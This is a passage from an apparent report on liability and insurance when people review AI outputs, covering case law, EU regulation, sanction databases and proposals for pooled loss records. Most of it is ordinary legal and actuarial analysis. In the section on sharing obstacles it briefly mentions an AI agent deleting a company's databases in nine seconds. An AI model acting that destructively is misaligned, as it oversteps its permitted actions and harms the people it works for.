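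Professionals such as doctors and lawyers are more exposed to liability because they owe their own duty to the patient, client or court and cannot hand it over to software. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. He said lawyers may use a reliable AI tool but remain responsible for checking what they file.

Jurors in a malpractice case decide whether the professional was careful enough, and an AI system's output can influence them. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) tested this with a case in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and lung cancer for 682. The study randomly assigned participants to read that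 the radiologist had used no AI, that an AI system had flagged the abnormality, or that the system had missed it too. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (lung cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

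The radiologist who overruled a correct AI system received less support than the one who used no AI, by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. Agreeing with a mistaken system did not reliably help, since the differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. Two other groups learned the AI's error rates, for example that half of its flags were false. This information helped the radiologist, most clearly in the brain-bleed case.

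The participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it gives radiologists who want to avoid lawsuits a reason to report whatever the AI flags, even when they think the AI is wrong. Some patients would then have unnecessary biopsies.

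### The deployer

A company can be negligent even if its reviewer did her best, for instance because it gave her too many cases or forbade her to override the AI. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

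Under Hand's formula, a company can be required to do more review than would save it money. The invented company's reviewers would need two extra minutes per decision to reach the competent standard. At $30 an hour, that would cost $100,000 a year and save only $80,000 in claims. But the formula also includes harm to the 190 other customers a year whom the extra review would protect and who never claim. If they lose more than about $105 each on average, the review is worth its cost and skipping it is negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, and a jury might simply ask whether the company behaved reasonably.

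In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer received AI output that no employee had checked. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot suggested he could claim the reduced fare after travelling, but linked to an airline webpage that contradicted this (*BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice Given by Website Chatbot*). In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*).

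Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The law firm Lerners quotes the tribunal as calling this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but it relied on the conventional reasoning that a company is responsible for what it tells customers on its own website. If an employee had approved the chatbot's answer first, Air Canada would have been liable for the employee's mistake as well.

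Careless review can be unlawful in itself if a contract or statute requires a person to decide. In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the patients allege that their health plans promised a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. They also repeat ProPublica's figure of 1.2 seconds per denial. Cigna replied that its doctors made the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx.

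The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He therefore let some of the patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as the plans' administrator. He also let a claim proceed under a California statute that reserves such denials for licensed physicians and other competent, licensed health professionals. He wrote that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm when spending 1.2 seconds on each request.

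At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so no court has found that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that it decided the plaintiffs' requests unlawfully. The judge also dismissed every claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he let them amend the complaint. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Trial was then set for November 30, 2027.

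The surviving claims depend on how Cigna made its decisions, and a patient can bring them without showing that her denial was wrong. The loss equation leaves out such claims because it assumes that every claim starts with a missed error. Suppose the invented company had promised each customer a human decision, and its reviewers approved half of the cases unread. It would break its promise 50,000 times a year, although only about 500 of those decisions would be wrong. Customers who received the right decision might win little or no money. In this part of the Cigna case, the patients want an injunction and the return of Cigna's gains. But the invented company would still have to pay for its defence, which can be expensive in a case with millions of documents.

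Such claims can also come years after the denial. Cigna denied a request from one plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, in February 2018, and he sued in July 2023. The judge dismissed two of his claims as too late but kept the one for breach of the administrator's duties, because its three-year deadline starts when the plaintiff has actual knowledge of the breach. Rentsch says he learned from ProPublica's 2023 article that Cigna used PxDx, although a letter from Cigna had mentioned it in 2016.

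In discrimination law, a deployer can be liable even if every reviewer acted in good faith. US law prohibits some practices that have a "disparate impact", meaning that they disadvantage a protected group, whether or not anyone intended this. A reviewer who approves rejections one at a time may find each of them reasonable and never notice that the system rejects older applicants more often. Checking individual cases therefore does little to prevent this kind of claim, and somebody has to compare outcomes across groups.

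### The provider

The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* supplies hiring software to employers, who make the final hiring decision. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplied software.

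In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The complaint alleged that employers had delegated part of their traditional role, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, to Workday's tools. Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet is not involved in deciding whom to hire. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency. She noted that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, so treating Workday as an agent adds a defendant.

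Workday later argued that its system could not reject anyone unless the employer took part. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin answered that Mobley's theory requires only that the AI take part in the decision, for example by giving an applicant a low score that the employer then sees. A person's involvement at the end of the process therefore did not remove Workday from the case. The order lets Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join. Workday says employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, although fewer people will qualify to join.

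The provider's liability may not depend on the employer's. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law and held that Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion To Dismiss* (2026). In March, she had ruled that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

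Injured people can also sue the provider under product liability law, often without having to prove carelessness. Such claims work best when an AI system controls a machine. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility even though the driver's job was to supervise the car. Product liability is a poor fit for a wrongly refused loan, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the law generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses.

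A deployer that pays a customer may want the provider to reimburse it. Software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability, often at the fees for the previous 12 months. Suppose the invented company pays its provider $60,000 a year under a contract with such a cap. A faulty update raises the customer claims it pays that year to $400,000, and an arbitrator finds the provider responsible for half. The company would recover $200,000 without the cap, but the cap limits its recovery to $60,000, so it bears the remaining $340,000.

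A provider's contract can require the company using its AI system (the deployer) to check the system's outputs before relying on them. The provider can then argue that the deployer breached the contract by missing the error. Such terms do not bind the deployer's injured customer, who never signed the contract. If she sues the provider and the contract includes an indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses), the provider may demand reimbursement from the deployer.

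### European law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch.

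These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review confirms that this deadline covers systems for employment and credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2, 2028.

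Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to fine a company that breaches them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for most companies, whichever is higher). The Act does not give injured people a right to damages, so a customer would have to sue under other laws, where she could point to a breach as evidence that the company was careless.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim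 compensation.

European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to each decision, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS similarly regards a decision as automated in effect if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, though it was not offering a legal interpretation. It recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations.

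In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further and applied Article 22 to the company that supplied a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sold the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA withheld details as a trade secret and argued that only the lender made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because only the agency could explain the score and it would have no duty to do so.

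The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to consumers with a poor score because of that score. How often reviewers agree with a system can therefore matter legally, even when the system is right. If the invented company's reviewers override 2.68% of decisions, the reason might be that the system is accurate and the staff are sensible, but a claimant could present the figure as proof that the company draws strongly on the AI's output.

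For physical injuries, the most important change is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive makes each step easier:

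- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A defendant who fails to do so faces a presumption that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

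The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. It cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else's mistake contributed, so the maker of a defective diagnostic tool would have to pay in full even if a radiologist should have caught the error. The maker could then try to recover part of the payment from the hospital. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused loan, so the invented company's customer would still have to rely on contract, negligence, discrimination or data protection law.

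### Whether human approval misplaces blame

Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts stressed mistakes by the operators and pilots, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed.

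*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Research suggests that people cannot do most of what these policies expect of them, so Green argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without making them safe. He argues that they also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

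The EDPS also warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability. It describes how England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, but its members could easily have shared the blame for the result.

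In civil cases, the law described above gives reviewers some protection, because employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes. They can still lose their jobs, professional licences or liberty. After the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but investigators had also faulted Uber's design.

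The case for naming a responsible person is that she may take more care and that an injured customer gains someone who can reconsider the decision. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support for the first point. Participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. However, those participants had instruments they could check. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who lacked expertise in the questions, did no better when paid for correct answers.

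Holding a reviewer accountable therefore seems useful only if she has the means to catch the error, and it need not involve making her pay. A company can give customers the name of someone with the power to reverse a decision while paying for mistakes itself, which keeps the financial pressure on the organisation that sets the workload and chooses the AI system. Professionals are a harder case because patients and clients rely on a doctor's or lawyer's personal judgement. Even so, it would be unfair to judge a radiologist by the standard of an unhurried expert if her hospital gives her 30 seconds per scan.

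### Records as evidence for either side

A detailed log could help the invented company defeat a claim or cause it to lose. A log showing that the reviewer opened the customer's file, spent four minutes on it and wrote a sensible reason for approving the refusal is good evidence of reasonable care. But if the log shows that she approved the refusal in two seconds, the customer's lawyer will show it to the jury as evidence of carelessness. Test results carry a similar risk. If a company knows that its reviewers catch 70% of errors and that competent reviewers would catch 90%, but does nothing, its test results are evidence of negligence.

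Companies may therefore prefer not to measure how well their reviewers catch errors. Suppose the invented company runs a seeded test and uses the results to raise its catch rate from 70% to 80%. Its claims fall from 15 to 10 a year, which should save $40,000. But if claimants obtain the test results and the average claim rises from $8,000 to $12,000, the expected annual loss is $120,000 again. Fewer customers are injured, but the company saves nothing on claims and must also pay for the test.

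Involving lawyers can sometimes keep the results of bias tests confidential. In May 2026, a judge in the Mobley case ruled that Workday did not have to hand over data from its bias tests, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data Disclosure* (2026). Workday had told her that its attorneys selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not business use, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The company kept this protection even though it had publicly mentioned that it tested for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to organise their tests under legal counsel.

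This advice creates a problem for insurers, who can use a seeded test for pricing only if they see the results. A company that tests its reviewers to get a lower premium is doing so for a business reason, so on the reasoning in the Workday ruling, a court might order it to give the results to claimants too. A careful company could either keep its results privileged and pay the same premium as a careless one, or share them with the insurer and risk giving claimants better evidence. An insurer that wants honest measurements would have to offer a discount large enough to outweigh that risk.

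Having no records is also risky. If a company never checked its reviewers, a jury may conclude that it did not care whether they were effective. Under the Product Liability Directive, a provider that cannot produce court-ordered evidence may face a presumption that its product was defective. The AI Act will make some logging compulsory. Courts can also penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so deleting an embarrassing log is far riskier than never having created it.

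### One error, several policies

One missed error can lead to claims under several insurance policies. If a radiologist approves an AI system's mistaken all-clear, the patient may sue the radiologist, the hospital and the AI provider. The radiologist's malpractice policy, the hospital's liability policy and the AI provider's technology policy may all have to cover the claims, subject to their exclusions. A biased hiring tool could lead to a claim against the employer, which its employment practices policy may cover, and another against the tool's provider.

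Each insurer may pay for a separate defence. If the invented company's customer sued the company, its provider and the consultant who designed the review process, and each defendant spent $5,000 on lawyers, an $8,000 loss would cost $23,000 in total. The insurers might then dispute how to divide the $8,000. Human approval often makes this dispute harder to settle, because each defendant can say that another had the last real chance to stop the error.

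## What loss records exist and what insurers would need

A fire insurer can look up how many buildings it covered last year, how many burned and what each fire cost. Nobody has a comparable record of oversight failures. Public sources list AI incidents, lawsuits and court sanctions, and insurers keep files on the claims they have paid. An insurer applying the loss equation to the invented company would find a little in these sources about claims and costs, and almost nothing about the miss rate.

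### Incident databases, lawsuits and claims files

The public AI Incident Database relies on news coverage and voluntary submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar database, the AI Incidents Monitor, based on reports from reputable news outlets. Both accept near misses in principle. But errors that reviewers catch rarely make the news, so nobody can use these records to calculate what share of errors reviewers catch.

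The OECD wants countries to collect information on AI incidents in the same form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. One group of criteria covers the AI system's task, including how autonomously it acts. This would help to distinguish an agent that works alone from a tool whose output a person must approve, but it would not show whether that person read the file before approving it. News reports also seldom give the number of decisions the system made, so an insurer cannot calculate an incident rate from them.

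Counts of lawsuits vary greatly depending on which cases are included. Generative-AI lawsuits in the United States grew 978% from 2021 to 2025 and passed 700 in total, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The figures come from a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurance firm Testudo. The Washington think tank CSIS treats the 978% as growth in the cumulative total in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). On that reading, people had filed about 65 such suits by the end of 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT came out, so Testudo probably defines generative AI broadly.

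Other counts are much lower. The consulting firm J.S. Held (2026) had found 426 AI lawsuits of any kind by the end of June 2026. Trout and colleagues filtered a George Washington University database for generative AI and similar systems and found 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025. Testudo has a commercial interest in the higher figure because it sells cover for harm caused by generative AI, as S&P Global reports.

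Few of these suits seem to be about a missed review. Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* reports that patent and copyright infringement were the most common claims in Testudo's count. Copyright cases also dominate J.S. Held's count. A lawsuit is also only an allegation, and many end in private settlements, so the public never learns what they cost.

Cyber incident data are better in some respects because the law requires companies to disclose some incidents. American states require companies to notify people whose data they have lost, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. These records might include a leak of customer files by an AI agent, but not a credit officer's wrongful refusal of a loan on an AI system's advice.

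Insurers' own claims files contain exact costs, the information public sources lack most. But most AI losses currently fall under policies that do not mention AI, so an insurer may never label them as AI losses. CSIS adds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or what they use them for, so they cannot count uses either. The files also leave out losses below the deductible. If the invented company had a $10,000 deductible on each claim and all 15 of its claims cost the average $8,000, its insurer would have no record of them.

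### The AIUC index

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and employs Trout, has tried to relate incidents to usage. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of usage, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the volume of messages and text processed, and what companies spend on access to AI models.

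Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by about 350%. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two of the series. The exception used only the two AI companies' disclosures, which are incomplete for 2023.

Trout and colleagues claim only that usage is growing much faster than incidents. They warn that three yearly data points cannot establish a statistical trend and that the incident index mixes very different things. For example, the companies' disclosures include banned accounts and removed content, which are often cases where harm was prevented. Most usage is by consumers, whereas the insurance is for businesses. The index also doesn't measure how severe incidents are, and Trout and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper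 that the worst ones are becoming more severe.

Under-reporting could account for much of the fall. If the share of incidents that the index's sources captured fell by four-fifths from 2023 to 2025, the true rate would not have changed. That would be a big drop in coverage, but Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as AI becomes routine. Their only comparison within a single provider also shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, in which case the 12% understates the real improvement.

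A falling incident rate supports AIUC's case that insurers can cover AI agents profitably. The published method and caveats make the index easy to check, but an insurer should not use it to set a price. Cutting the invented company's expected loss by 80%, from $120,000 to $24,000, would assume that its errors and its reviewers had improved as much as the ratio did, and the index does not measure reviewers.

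### Court sanctions for unchecked citations

Courts have produced the closest thing to a public loss record of failed oversight. A lawyer who files a brief written with AI has a clear duty to check it. Citing a precedent that does not exist is plainly an error, and a competent reviewer can find it in minutes by looking up the case.

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

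Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on October 12, when it had 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People representing themselves also outnumber lawyers in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), where they account for 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected incidents and lawyers account for 18%.

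Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list a payment of more than $1. The median of those payments is $3,000, and 69 are for $5,000 or more. If the other lawyers paid nothing, the median for all 587 is zero. The largest payment was $110,204 in fines and legal fees, in an Oregon case that the judge called "a notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal. In Canada, one lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs, which an expert described as the country's highest figure so far, according to Law Times (2026). Other lawyers received warnings, compulsory training or suspensions.

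An insurer could not apply these figures to the hypothetical company. Opposing lawyers and judges have good reason to check the citations in a court filing. A customer refused a loan usually can't see the reasoning behind the decision and has nobody paid to check it. Fabricated citations are therefore probably much more likely to be discovered than wrongful loan refusals.

The amounts also depend on factors other than harm, such as the lawyer's candor. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes sanctions as unevenly applied. Some costs do not appear as penalties. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. The database lists no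 monetary penalty for the case, although both sides lost the result of the arbitration.

No one knows how many court filings were written with AI either, so the rate of hallucinations in them can't be calculated. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. But if people had used AI to write filings in only 1% of those court cases, the rate among them would be about one in 420. Researchers have tried to estimate the share of filings written with AI by running them through detection software. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test behind one estimate did not include legal text and that these tools often flag human writing.

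Without a denominator, it is also hard to tell which lawyers are riskier. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may check less carefully, or they may file most of the briefs in the courts where these errors come to light. Tools are also hard to compare, because only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool.

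Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the reason for the decline is unclear. He largely credits better AI models and tools, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. Lawyers may be catching more of the errors, or judges may have stopped writing about each one. The database doesn't include invented cases that lawyers delete before filing, so the AI's error rate is as hard to separate from the lawyers' miss rate here as it is at the hypothetical company.

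### The minimum record

Trout and colleagues propose a list of fields for a shared incident database, including the type of system, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the root causes and any technical evidence. Their preliminary list has no separate field for the number of uses or for whether a person reviewed the output. An insurer that wanted to price human oversight would need at least the following:

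| Field | What the company records | What an insurer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure count | AI decisions made in the period, and what counts as one decision | Turning claims into a rate |
| Model version | The model, its instructions and its settings | Keeping an old system's losses apart from the current one's |
| Autonomy level | Whether a person had to approve the output, could interrupt the system or read a sample afterwards | Comparing companies that use the same form of oversight |
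| What the reviewer saw | The screen, files and warnings in front of her | Judging whether a competent reviewer could have caught the error |
| Time spent | Time on the case, and her workload that day | Detecting overload and unread approvals |
| Decision | Approval, change, rejection or interruption, with her reason | Linking later harm to a particular review |
| Seeded-test results | Planted errors and catches by type of error, and false alarms | Estimating the miss rate |
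| Harm | Who lost what, even if nobody claimed | Estimating how many missed errors lead to a claim |
| Date discovered | The date of discovery next to the date of the decision | Estimating how many claims are still to come |
| Cost | Compensation, legal fees and repairs, each on its own line | Estimating severity |
| Recovery from others | Money from the AI provider or another insurer | Working out the net loss and avoiding double counting |

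The company has to log the review of every decision, because losses alone can mislead. Suppose that reviewers at the invented company spent less than ten seconds on the decisions behind nine of its 15 claims. An insurer can't tell from the claims files whether hurried reviews were riskier, because that depends on how common they were among all decisions. If 60% of all reviews were that short, hurried and slower reviews led to claims at the same rate. If only 20% were, a hurried review was six times as likely as a slower one to lead to a claim.

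Complaints alone are not enough to fill in the harm field. According to Trout and colleagues, a failing AI agent often keeps running normally while producing plausible but wrong output, so the company may have to look for harm by following a sample of decisions to their outcomes.

When several insurers combine their records, a loss that one company partly recovers from another can be counted as two incidents. If a company pays a customer $8,000 and its AI provider reimburses $3,000, the company's insurer might record a loss of $5,000 and the provider's insurer one of $3,000. The combined data would then show two smaller incidents instead of one $8,000 incident. A shared incident number would prevent this. Public data already contains duplicates, as Trout and colleagues found four disputes entered twice among 415 entries in the litigation database.

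Companies will resist a long form, and some reviewers of Trout and colleagues' paper warned that it would be hard to collect enough detail without overburdening them. But companies can keep most of the record themselves, and software can log the version, the screen, the time and the decision automatically. The invented company could send its insurer a short annual return: 100,000 decisions, one model version, approval required for each decision, 210 of 300 planted errors caught, and 15 claims costing $120,000. It would share the detailed logs only for a large claim or an audit. The return should give team results rather than individual ones, since 30 planted errors per reviewer are too few to judge individuals and nobody outside the company needs their names.

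### Ways to pool the records

The hypothetical company has only 15 claims a year, but 100 similar companies would have about 1,500. Other industries have pooled their loss records in several ways, each of which provides a different part of what insurers need.

In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists studied malpractice insurers' files on closed claims to learn what had gone wrong. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get, although hospitals were also adopting better monitoring equipment. The same method would suit oversight failures, because experts could judge from each file whether competent review would have prevented the loss. But the files cover only cases that led to a claim, and they become available only after the claim closes, when the insured company may have already replaced its AI system several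 times.

Near misses are easier to collect through a scheme like the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to the US space agency NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. A reviewer who almost approved a dangerous action by an AI system could use a similar scheme to report what misled her. Voluntary reports cannot show how often near misses happen, though, because a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to file them.

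In 2021, several large cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, a company that combines their data and gives members the analysis. A similar body for AI would have the loss amounts that incident databases lack, and its members could require policyholders to report exposure in a standard form. Its main drawback is that outsiders, including companies trying to improve their reviewers, might not see the results.

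CSIS, like Trout and colleagues, wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to host an AI incident database modelled on the aviation system. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. The database is still only a proposal. If reporting were voluntary, careful companies would report more incidents than careless ones, so the companies with the most reported incidents might well be the safest.

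Mandatory reporting avoids that problem, but existing laws cover little of the information this kind of insurance needs. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The rules for hiring and credit systems have been postponed until December 2027, so few reports about those systems are likely before then. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Trout and colleagues point out that much of the data collected under the Act will be available only to the authorities.

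In the United States, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York has passed a similar law. Both laws target catastrophic risks, so a company whose reviewer approved a wrongful refusal would not have to report it under either.

### Obstacles to sharing

Trout and colleagues argue that AI data should be easier to share than cyber data, because the rate at which a system invents statements neither helps attackers nor reveals personal information. This is true of the AI system's error rate but less so of the reviewers' miss rate, because claimants could obtain the test results.

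Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They conclude that voluntary schemes will never collect reports of the most embarrassing near misses and that governments will have to require some disclosure. A law could also bar claimants from using reports made to a shared database while leaving them free to obtain the company's original logs. Claimants would lose no evidence they could have obtained before, and companies would have less reason to withhold reports.

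Removing names helps disguise routine losses, but anyone who follows the news could still recognise an event as unusual as an agent deleting a company's databases in nine seconds. A pool could either publish such cases only as part of a larger group or withhold them until the litigation has ended.

Rivalry between insurers may be harder to overcome. An insurer with many claims can price more accurately than a newcomer, and it gives up that advantage by sharing its data. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data lose their value within months, so insurers gain little by keeping them private. The argument is reasonable, but AIUC is a young company with a short claims history and has more to gain from a shared database than an established insurer does. Some large insurers may still accept the argument, since employees of QBE and Generali contributed to the paper.

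Antitrust law leaves insurers some room to share loss data. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act largely leaves insurance regulation to the states, and according to Trout and colleagues it allows insurers to pool claims data. The EU let its special exemption for joint studies by insurers expire in 2017, so insurers there have to assess each scheme under ordinary competition law. In either place, sharing past losses is legally much safer than discussing future premiums.

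Some parts of the record go out of date faster than others. An update to an AI system can change its error rate and mix of errors overnight. Gallagher Re wants insurers to keep testing AI systems as developers update them, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The cost of settling a wrongful refusal, the share of injured customers who claim and how long they take to claim usually change more slowly, because they depend mainly on people and the law.

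A pool could therefore supply the figures that change slowly, while each company measures the ones that change quickly. Suppose pooled claims show that 5% of missed errors of the invented company's kind lead to a claim, at an average of $8,000, or $400 per missed error. The company then installs a new version of its system. It estimates from expert checks that the system will make 600 errors a year, and from a seeded test that reviewers will catch 60% of them. The company can then expect to miss 240 errors a year and pay $96,000 in claims for them. It can work this out within weeks instead of waiting years for customers to sue. But if the new version makes a kind of error that the old one never made, the $400 figure may be badly wrong for that error until the first claims arrive.

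## What insurance policies now cover and exclude

Most business policies do not mention AI, so insurers already cover many AI errors without the records they would need to price them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes this "silent" cover, which a policy neither explicitly grants nor excludes, in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' policies. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 showed that policies for other risks might have to pay for cyber losses. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then began requiring property reinsurance contracts to either grant or exclude cyber cover, as Leung and colleagues recount. Insurers are now making the same choice about AI, with some adding exclusions and others selling affirmative cover, which names AI losses and states the terms for paying them.

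### One missed error and six policies

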